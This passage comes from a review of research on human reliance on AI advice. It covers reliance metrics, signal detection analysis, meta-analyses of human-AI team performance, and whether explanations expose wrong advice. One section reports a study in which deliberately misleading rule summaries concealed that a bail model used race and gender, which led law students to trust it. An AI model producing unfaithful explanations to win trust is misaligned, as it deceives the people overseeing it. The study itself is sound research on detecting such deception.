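RAIR and RSR also have a weakness, because the user's first answers determine which cases count. An expert who is wrong at first only on very hard cases will have a RAIR based on those cases, while a beginner's will include many easy ones. Comparing the two could make the expert look bad at taking advice. Random assignment largely avoids this problem in comparisons of explained and unexplained advice, but it doesn't help with comparisons between levels of skill.

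### Separating discernment from readiness to follow

In the example, RAIR improved but RSR got worse, so neither ratio alone shows whether the user became better at telling right advice from wrong. Signal detection theory combines the two ratios to measure this.

The theory pictures each piece of opposing advice as more or less convincing to the user. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the user follows any advice that is convincing enough to pass a threshold. Following right advice is a hit, and following wrong advice is a false alarm. When users never abandon an answer the AI shares, the hit rate is RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. If both kinds of advice vary in a bell curve of the same width, two numbers describe the user:

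d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.91) is about 1.34. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages for right and wrong advice, and is zero for someone who cannot tell the two apart. The bias, c, shows where the threshold lies. It is negative if the user tends to accept advice and positive if they tend to reject it.

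Without explanations, d′ is 0.47 − 0 = 0.47 and c is −0.24. With explanations, d′ is 1.34 − 0.97 = 0.37 and c is −1.15. The user becomes slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong and much more willing to follow either.

The fall in RSR from 0.50 to 0.17 exaggerates how much discernment the user lost. Someone whose d′ stayed at 0.47, but who lowered their threshold enough to switch in 20 of the 22 cases, would hold firm in about 2.3 of the 12 cases that RSR covers. Nearly all of the drop from 6 to 2 therefore comes from a greater readiness to follow the advice.

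The AI is right in 22 of the 34 disagreements, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this user would do better by deferring more often, but only slightly. With a d′ of 0.47, even the best threshold would give an average of only 80.4 right answers, compared with about 85 for a d′ of 1.5. If an explanation only makes people readier to follow the AI, it could be replaced by an instruction to follow the AI.

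An experimenter could not detect a difference between d′ values of 0.47 and 0.37 with a single user, because with 34 disagreements in each condition the difference would have a standard error of about 0.7. Even with nearly 200 such users in each condition, the difference would be only about twice its standard error. The value of d′ also depends on the assumption of two equally wide bell curves. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is a simpler measure that does not require this assumption. In the example, it falls more steeply than d′, from 18 percentage points to 8.

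Experimenters can test whether explanations affect people's use of right and wrong advice differently even if they have not recorded first judgements. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues compared how much written rationales raised the odds of following right and wrong advice. The difference was 0.143 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.165 (p = .387). This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

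*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies signal detection theory to AI-assisted decisions. It argues that the design of an AI aid can change how much evidence people demand before they decide, and that accuracy and agreement rates can hide this change. Its results suggest that the design can affect experts in the subject too.

### What the two numbers show in real experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate on its test data, but the researchers chose 16 reviews for each person so that the AI would be right on exactly half. One group saw only the AI's advice. The other group also saw the words that had influenced the advice, highlighted using LIME.

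| | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Advice and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

The increase in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the change in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). The first group had a high RSR because it rejected most advice, whether right or wrong. It followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time and right advice 29.6% of the time, which gives a d′ of only 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

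With highlighted words, d′ rises to 0.23, so these explanations may have improved people's discernment as well as their readiness to follow. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people did not simply follow the AI more often, because RSR would then have fallen significantly, but a real fall might not be significant in a sample of this size. People followed right advice 9.3 percentage points more often and wrong advice 2.4 points more often. The gap of 6.9 points is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 6 based on the reported test statistics if the two changes are independent. Each ratio was also based on only about four cases per person. People who saw the explanations did not do significantly better than they had done alone, so their reliance was not appropriate by the team's own definition, which requires complementary performance.

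Casolin and colleagues tested different kinds of explanation on 274 people and found that none improved any form of reliance compared with advice without explanations. Explanations that included examples increased reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand. They also report that when Cabitza and colleagues applied their odds ratios to four medical studies, explanations were associated with more automation bias, while the evidence on beneficial influence was mixed.

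Across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people followed opposing advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. They were about as discerning as the imaginary user without explanations, but they were reluctant to follow opposing advice, while that user was willing. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with them and was right in about 21, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. They got roughly 17.5 of these 34 cases right, and would have got 21 right by always deferring to the AI.

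Berger and colleagues used the same data to simulate a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice, settles each disagreement. That person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.48. People who saw the advice and could weigh it were no better at telling right advice from wrong than someone who had answered the question without it. This is a rough calculation from overall averages. In half of the datasets, different people made the decisions with and without advice, so some of the rates presumably do not reflect individuals changing their minds.

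Separating d′ from c also shows what kind of help people need. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, so Berger and colleagues calculate that people could have closed the gap with the two-person procedure just by taking more advice. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Taking more or less advice would have helped little, and only a large improvement in discernment could have closed the gap.

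Four of the datasets included explanations, adding 50,390 decisions under 16 conditions. Berger and colleagues expected explanations to increase both sensitivity and readiness to follow advice, but found no clear pattern in either. This is weaker evidence against explanations than one might expect from so many decisions, because the conditions were mixed. In three, people saw an explanation but not the AI's prediction; in one, the heat map was random; and in another, people saw the AI's accuracy instead of an explanation.

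### Twenty-two studies without a common measure

For their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work published since 2018 and kept 22 of the 729 results. Ten of the studies took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

| Measure | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
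| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Accuracy after an initial disagreement | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so practice in the field as a whole is probably worse than in the studies they reviewed. They count accuracy after an initial disagreement as a measure of appropriate reliance, but in the hundred cases this accuracy rose from 62% to 65% while the user's discernment fell.

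Researchers have paid more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance. According to the review's list of measures, five studies reported over-reliance but not under-reliance, and only one of those five also reported RAIR. In the other four, an explanation that made people suspicious of all advice would look like a success unless the researchers also noticed a loss of accuracy.

Studies that report "over-reliance" may measure different things. In their table of eight outcomes, Raees and Papangelis label a mistake shared by the user and the AI as over-reliance. But the formula in their appendix counts only right answers that users changed to wrong ones, and divides them by all initial disagreements. For the user without explanations, over-reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%, using the table, and 6 out of 34, or 18%, using the formula. Schemmer and colleagues also use the term for right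 answers that users abandoned after wrong advice. As a share of the cases where this could have happened, over-reliance is 6 out of 12, or 50%.

The review classifies the effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven studies, negative in five, and absent or unclear in six. The studies tested many kinds of intervention besides explanations, and the tally is hard to interpret because the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same hundred decisions. Only two of the 22 studies reported both a traditional measure (over- or under-reliance) and one from the appropriateness view (RAIR or RSR), so there is little basis for converting results from one to the other.

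Raees and Papangelis call for standard measures and suggest that a common framework could start from cases where either the user's first judgement or the AI's advice is correct, but not both. Signal detection theory would fit such a framework, but the measures they found do not include d′, its measure of sensitivity. Readers can estimate d′ for the nine studies that reported both relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

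## Task performance and the benchmarks it is compared with

People who can tell right advice from wrong should make better decisions, but "better" needs a benchmark. In a large meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone distinguish two. They call it human augmentation when people with AI advice do better than people without it. When people with AI advice do better than both people alone and the AI alone, most of the field calls it complementary performance, or synergy. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) treat synergy as the key challenge in bringing AI into critical decisions.

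In the hundred cases, the user alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80. A user who defers to the AI in half of their disagreements gets 75, so the advice has helped, but an employer who cared only about accuracy would do better to use the AI alone. Complementary performance, in which the user and the AI together do better than either alone, requires at least 81. A user who picked the right answer in every disagreement would get 92, but the screen may not show enough information to do that.

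### An AI about as accurate as its users

Much of the early evidence for explanations supports only the weaker claim. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight experiments with explanations in which the AI would have done better without the human. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is so much more accurate than people, they can rarely correct it.

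Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their main study had 1,626 participants. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

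About 100 people took part in each of these conditions:

- They worked without the AI.
- They saw the AI's answer and its confidence.
- They also saw an explanation of that answer.
- They saw explanations of the AI's two most likely answers.
- They saw the second explanation only when the AI's confidence was low.

For the reviews, LIME selected the words to highlight, and another group saw phrases that a person had chosen. For the LSAT, a person wrote all the explanations. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by always following the AI.

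People shown only the AI's answer and confidence, without any explanation, achieved complementary performance on all three tasks, meaning they were more accurate than both unaided people and the AI alone. They got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. Their relative improvement over unaided people was 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews, accuracy was 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer (p = 0.24), and the phrases chosen by a person did not help significantly either. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) later analysed the two review tasks and estimated effects of between −2 and +1 percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals that rule out gains of more than about two points. The original study was therefore large enough to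 detect a substantial benefit.

The small overall effect combined two larger, opposite ones. On beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer accepted its advice more often whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people who saw the explanation were about 5% more accurate when the AI made a mistake. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise those mistakes for themselves.

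The confidence score alone may account for the gain on beer reviews. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was highest and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who followed it on the first 25 and judged the rest alone, with the average unaided accuracy of 82%, would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 out of 50, or 89%, exactly what advised people achieved. This assumes that people find the low-confidence reviews no harder than the others, which is probably too generous. To improve on this rule, an explanation would have to help people find the seven mistakes among the low-confidence answers without making them doubt the 18 right ones.

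### Averages over hundreds of results

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that complementary performance was possible. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked at whether it occurs more generally. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effects. Every experiment measured how the human performed alone, how the AI performed alone and how the two performed together.

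Vaccaro and colleagues combined results from such different tasks using Hedges' g, which divides a difference in average performance by the standard deviation. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large.

| Results included | Effects | g against the better of human and AI | g against human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
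| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| With explanations | 142 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| Without explanations | 228 | −0.21 | 0.65 |

On average, AI advice helped people, but the human-AI pair did worse than the better partner alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The results varied greatly, and the average partly reflects which tasks researchers chose, since the AI was the better partner in two-thirds of them. The figure of 0.64 may also be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the comparison with humans alone, though not in the comparison with the better partner.

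The gain on creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, was not significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the loss on decision tasks, which include decision support.

Performance depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They cite an experiment in which people classifying birds were 81% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate alone, and the two together were 90% accurate. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with its help.

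Reluctance to take advice could produce part of this pattern. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. At those rates, the user in the hundred cases would get 75 right (70 + 7.5 − 2.4), five fewer than the AI alone. If the user had 80 right and the AI 70, the same rates would give just under 80 (80 + 4.1 − 4.4), almost the same as the user alone. The user is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in both calculations. But reluctance does not explain why pairs with a stronger human gained, so Vaccaro and colleagues may be right about those gains.

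Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the results with and without explanations come largely from different experiments with different tasks. But it agrees with the randomised results of Bansal and colleagues. Haag (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People with explained advice did better than people with no support, but explanations added only a small gain over advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation had no significant effect.

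*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analyses the same 74 papers and argues that most experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only ten of the papers had conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, explanations were associated with a gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without it, they were associated with a loss (g = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11).

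The idea is plausible, since people need to see outcomes to learn what a bad explanation looks like. But no experiment in the set varied the feedback, and only 24 effects combine feedback with explanations. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which is in the set, had 11 conditions with both explanations and feedback, so it may supply nearly half of the 24. In all 11, people and the AI together outperformed either alone, but they also did so in the conditions without explanations. Adjusting for other study features one at a time did not change the direction of the association.

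*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update from the team behind the 2024 meta-analysis, includes 1,955 effects comparing people with and without AI. The average effect of combining people with AI is 0.53 relative to humans alone and −0.35 relative to whichever of the two performs better alone. Only 171 of the effects come with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the human contributed anything.

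People working with AI do sometimes outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better of the human and the model working alone (0.484). The experiment used only three demand sequences, so the result may not hold for others.

### What a rational user could have scored

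Beating the AI's 80 by one point is complementary performance, but it may still be a poor use of the available information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, compares users with a hypothetical rational agent. The agent sees the case, the user's own answer and the AI's advice, and knows how often each answer is right in cases that look like this one. It picks the answer more likely to be right, and its average score is the rational benchmark, R. If it had to use only the user's answers or only the AI's for every case, it would choose the AI's and score 80, the rational baseline, R₀.

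Suppose the AI's confidence is high in 20 of the 34 disagreements, and the AI is right in 18 of those 20. In the other 14, the AI is right in 4 and the user in 10. The agent follows the AI in the 20 and the user in the 14, and gets 58 + 18 + 10 = 86. Even the most careful user can therefore count on only six of the last 12 points from the information on this screen.

Now suppose that a real user follows the AI in 27 of the disagreements, 19 times when it is right and 8 times when it is wrong. The user's score, B, is 58 + 19 + 4 = 81. If the agent also had to follow the AI 27 times, it would do so in the 20 high-confidence cases and in any 7 of the others, for an average of 58 + 18 + 2 + 5 = 83. This score, Rᵐ, splits the user's shortfall in two:

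reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀) = (86 − 83) / (86 − 80) = 50%

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀) = (83 − 81) / (86 − 80) = 33%

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. The remaining 17% is the single point the user gained over the AI. The split resembles the one between bias and sensitivity in signal detection theory, but it measures each failing by the points lost, so a badly placed threshold matters little if it loses few points.

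Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the LSAT task. Participants followed the AI more often than the rational agent would have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all of their shortfall from the rational benchmark was discrimination loss. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that the rational benchmark was barely higher than the baseline, so the experiment could hardly have produced complementary performance with any explanation.

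These benchmarks are hard to estimate. In the main analysis, the team assumed that each experiment's results contained everything there was to know about the task. An agent that knows this much about 20 LSAT questions knows which ones the AI got wrong, so its score is closer to the 92 of the hundred cases than to the 86. The gap between participants and the benchmark therefore includes points that nobody could have gained from the information on the screen. The team also made a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases, and reports that this estimate supports the same conclusions.

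*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that how much a human-AI pair can achieve depends on the joint value of the AI's information and the human's, not on the AI's accuracy alone. Suppose a user gets 70 of 100 cases right. If an AI gets 80 right, including all 70 that the user gets right, choosing between their answers can never yield more than 80. An AI that gets only 65 right, but is right on 25 of the 30 cases the user gets wrong, raises the ceiling to 95.

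### What an explanation could add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman extend the benchmark to explanations and prove that an explanation has no value to a rational agent who already has the case and the prediction. The software computes the explanation from them, so the explanation adds no information about the right answer. If the agent has all the model's inputs, the prediction is redundant too.

The proof still leaves room for explanations to help. Its agent already knows how often the model fails on every kind of case, which a loan officer does not know and hopes to learn. The proof shows that explanations can help only people who do not make full use of the information they have, and that surely includes most people.

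Guo and colleagues propose three quantities to estimate:

- The theoretic value is how much the rational agent gains from seeing the details of each case, compared with knowing only the overall odds.
- The human-complementary value is how much of that gain people's unexplained decisions fail to capture.
- The behavioural value is how much explanations change the average score of real people.

A researcher can estimate the first two before showing anyone an explanation. If either is close to zero, explanations can do little to improve task performance.

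On the beer and book reviews, the explanations themselves contained almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the lack of benefit, but they applied it only after the results were known.

People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they had more room to improve. Heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13) and similar examples raised it by 8. However, highlighting words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Random highlights don't explain the AI's answer, so most of the gain from heat maps may have had little to do with their content. Since the AI was far more accurate than people, anything that made them more willing to follow it would have raised their accuracy.

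### If the AI is simply better

When the AI is far more accurate than the user, as with the hotel reviews, the user can maximise accuracy by always following it. Calibrating trust then looks pointless, and an explanation that leads people to think for themselves may make their decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues' results support this objection, since human-AI pairs did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the human.

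The objection is often right about accuracy. It fails only where users can tell when the AI is more likely to be wrong than right, and the evidence that explanations help them do so is weak. Most replies to the objection concern things that average accuracy does not measure.

Some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose that missing a tumour is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary biopsy, and that an AI reports "no tumour" for two groups of patients. It is right for 94% of one group and 99% of the other. A radiologist who always follows it will be as accurate as possible. But in the first group, following it has an expected harm of 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 per patient, compared with 0.94 for a biopsy. In the second, the figures are 0.2 and 0.99. She should order biopsies for the first group only, so she needs to know how far to trust the AI in each. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue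 for keeping people involved where they can prevent rare but very harmful errors. An experiment that reports only average accuracy will not show whether people can do this.

A model's accuracy can also change with conditions. If a recession cuts a loan model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, an officer who always follows it will do worse than she would alone, and may not notice. People may not be good at catching such failures. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues tested people and AI together on three tasks with cases unlike the AI's training data, and the pairs still did not beat the AI alone. A bank might do better to check the model's predictions against repayments than to rely on each officer's judgement, though repayments take time to come in.

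The last reply is that someone has to answer for the decision. Bansal and colleagues point out that law or ethics may rule out leaving decisions about bail or medical care to an AI, and that the person who decides remains accountable. Where full automation is not an option, Vaccaro and colleagues accept the unaided human as a suitable benchmark, so a judge who gets 75 cases out of a hundred right with the AI's help would count as an improvement on one who gets 70 right alone. But the judge could still get 80 right by following the AI every time. Anyone who objects to that has to argue that the judge's own consideration of each case is worth five extra mistakes, or find a way for the judge to consider each case without making them.

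## Whether explanations help people recognise wrong advice

A loan model recommends refusing an applicant, and the chart beside its advice has a long bar for missed payments. The loan officer checks the applicant's file, finds no missed payments, realises that the system has confused two people with the same name, and approves the loan. Explanations are supposed to calibrate trust in roughly this way. For that to happen regularly, five premises have to be true:

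1. The explanation is accurate about what the model used.
2. It looks different when the advice is wrong.
3. The user reads it.
4. The user knows enough to judge it.
5. The user responds to what the explanation contains, and not just to its being there.

If all the premises hold, users will reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice. According to DARPA's 2021 briefing, explanations help more when the AI is wrong. But Bansal and colleagues found that on two of their three tasks, explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. An explanation that fails on any one premise can produce a result like this, so each premise needs its own evidence.

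### Explanations that hide what the model used

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built explanations to mislead people about a model for bail decisions. They had records of about 32,000 defendants released by US courts, with 37 features for each, and asked 47 law students which features a model should and should not use. The students mostly wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then trained a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. It classified 83% of the defendants in a test set correctly.

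They also generated three summaries of this classifier, each a short set of if-then rules, and measured how often each summary's predictions matched the classifier's. Forty-one of the students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the summaries, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Same prediction as the classifier | Would deploy the model |
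|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary 1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but a difference between 9% and 88% is much too large to be due to chance. The model was the same in every row, so its trustworthiness cannot explain any of the differences in trust.

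The trick works because features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value and the model uses only one of them. A summary that uses the other will always match the model's output but misidentify the feature the model used. Lakkaraju and Bastani define fidelity as agreement between outputs, so they call this perfect fidelity. The summary's fidelity is poor in the stricter sense of describing what the model computed. A developer who reports 98% fidelity may mean only that the summary's outputs match the model's 98% of the time.

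One remedy is to change the inputs and see how the output changes, since changing a feature the model doesn't use will have no effect. Another is to let users ask questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students explore the classifier, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, and a user has to suspect a problem with race before asking about it.

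The experiment shows that an explanation designed to mislead people can do so, but not how often ordinary explanations mislead them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that ordinary explanation software can give different results for the same model and data, and that an unfaithful explanation can also lead people to distrust good advice.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reply that a user making a single decision doesn't much need to know how the model reached its answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. The justification misdescribes how they got there, but if it is a valid proof, anyone can use it to check the answer. On this view, an explanation must describe the model accurately only when the user can't check the answer and has to judge it by the model's reasons.

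### What a wrong answer looks like

Fok and Weld's main claim is that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a solution. Without an explanation, the user can accept the answer, ignore it, or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the user can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, for many problems in computer science, such as the NP-complete problems, finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick.

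What users can check with an explanation matters more than what kind of explanation it is. Users can verify where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence if they trust its source, but they can't verify from highlights alone whether a film review is positive. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI wrongly classifies a review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. A reader who looks only at the highlights will agree and miss the reviewer's conclusion that the film was terrible.

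Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier papers. In five of them, they judge that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In another three, people and the AI also did better together, but they did so with or without explanations. In the other 21, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer, and people and the AI together didn't outperform both working alone. The pattern is very consistent, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations. The five successes also came from mazes and questions with definite answers, so some other feature of such tasks could be responsible.

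For most decisions, the explanation shows users which features mattered, and they have to look for something odd. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this kind of check seldom works. The AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, so nothing looks odd. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case a user who rejects the advice because of the explanation rejects a correct answer.

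How much the second problem matters depends on how often the AI is right. Take the hundred cases again, with an AI that gets 80 right. Suppose the explanation looks odd in 10 of the 20 wrong cases and 16 of the 80 right ones. A user who followed the AI except when the explanation looked odd would get 80 − 16 + 10 = 74 right, compared with 80 if they ignored the explanations. The user would break even if the rate of odd explanations were four times as high for wrong advice as for right advice, but here it is only two and a half times as high.

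The same explanations are useful to someone who has already formed a view. In the 34 cases where this user and the AI disagree, the AI is right in 22 and the user in 12. If explanations look odd at the same rates as before, an average of 6 odd explanations will accompany wrong advice and 4.4 will accompany right advice. A user who keeps their own answer when they disagree and the explanation looks odd, and otherwise follows the AI, gets 58 + 17.6 + 6 = 81.6 right. This is a small gain over the AI's 80, and it comes from combining two weak signals, the disagreement and the odd explanation.

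Many explanations may not give people even a weak sign that advice is wrong. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports that users of Merlin, a bird identification app, complained that heat maps showed which parts of a photograph mattered but not why. A heat map that highlights the wing could look the same whether or not the model had interpreted the wing's markings correctly. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found that people had some ability to tell when an AI was right, and that adding an explanation did not significantly change that ability.

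Some evidence suggests that explanations do help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* describes people without medical training who interpreted radiology reports with an AI's help. When they and the AI were both wrong, their judgements shifted to the right answer when they saw the AI's explanation. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance don't count these corrections. However, the same explanations also unsettled people who had been right, which makes the shift weaker evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

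Some advice can't be verified. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical files, for whom the AI gives the same advice. One repays and the other defaults. If appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, a loan officer should follow the AI for one applicant and not for the other, despite having no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to call reliance appropriate when the user follows either the AI or their own judgment, whichever is *expected* to do better given what the user can know at the time. An explanation could help with that by identifying a type of applicant the model tends to misjudge, but it could not help anyone pick out which of two identical applicants will default.

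### Whether checking is worth the effort

An explanation that exposes a mistake doesn't help someone who doesn't look at it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort and benefit of checking, though not always consciously. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to.

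A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in most of the experiments, was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall, so the explanation always showed the mistake and people needed no special knowledge to recognise it. The results therefore depend mostly on whether people looked at the route.

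In the first experiment, the drawn route reduced over-reliance for large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference for small (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that solving a small maze takes hardly more effort than checking a route, whereas solving a large one takes much more. Accuracy on the large mazes also rose, so people were probably not just rejecting more advice regardless of whether it was right.

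The second experiment gave the route in words ("left, up, right"). People followed wrong advice more often than with the drawn route, and about as often as with no explanation. The directions described the path as fully as the drawing did, but took more work to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments failed for a similar reason. For instance, someone judging the fat in a meal may find a list of ingredients just as hard to judge as a photograph.

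In the third version, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never followed wrong advice. This shows that people will reject advice they know to be wrong, but a real system can seldom mark its own mistakes so clearly, because software that could detect the crossing would normally find another route.

In the fourth experiment, people earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They relied less on wrong advice when the bonus was higher, and the size of the bonuses helps to explain why. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, so catching its mistakes was worth at most 12.5 cents per maze with the high bonus and a quarter of a cent with the low one. The study's usual rate of $4 for 20 minutes pays 12.5 cents for about 38 seconds of work and a quarter of a cent for less than one second, which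 is too short for almost anyone to check a large maze.

By the same calculation, if the AI were wrong on only one maze in a hundred, checking could earn at most half a cent with the high bonus. Users of a very accurate system therefore have little personal reason to read its explanations, even if its rare mistakes are serious for someone else. An employer who wants them to read the explanations has to give them time and a reason to do so.

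In the experiments, similar participants over-relied on AI less when checking its advice took less effort or paid more, which suggests that over-reliance is not inevitable. The experiments do not show how common such favourable conditions are outside maze tasks.

### Knowing enough to object

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared a subject people felt they knew something about with one they did not. One group of 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and another group of 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of people reported knowing more about the first subject.

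Wang and Yin tested whether explanations improved people's understanding of a model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and calibrated their trust in it. Each participant judged 32 cases, first alone and then after seeing the model's prediction. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw one of four kinds: the importance of each feature, each feature's contribution to the prediction, similar cases or a counterfactual. The effects differed greatly between the two tasks. On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims.

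This fits the idea that users need knowledge to judge an explanation, but the two tasks also differ in their data, their models and how strongly people feel about the subject. People can also be familiar with crime without being good at predicting it.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a study in which Morrison and colleagues asked people to classify birds with help from an AI, and gave some of them explanations that were deliberately wrong or did not fit the picture. The incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. If an explanation mentions a hooked bill and the bird's bill is straight, an experienced birdwatcher will probably notice, but a beginner may conclude that a hooked bill looks like the one in the picture.

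A later experiment on architectural styles suggests that beginners learn false information from incorrect explanations. Incorrect written explanations led people to make worse decisions while they had the AI's help, and to perform worse when they later did the task without it. Errors in an explanation don't alert people to wrong advice if they can't judge the explanation.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help professionals recognise wrong advice, in a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

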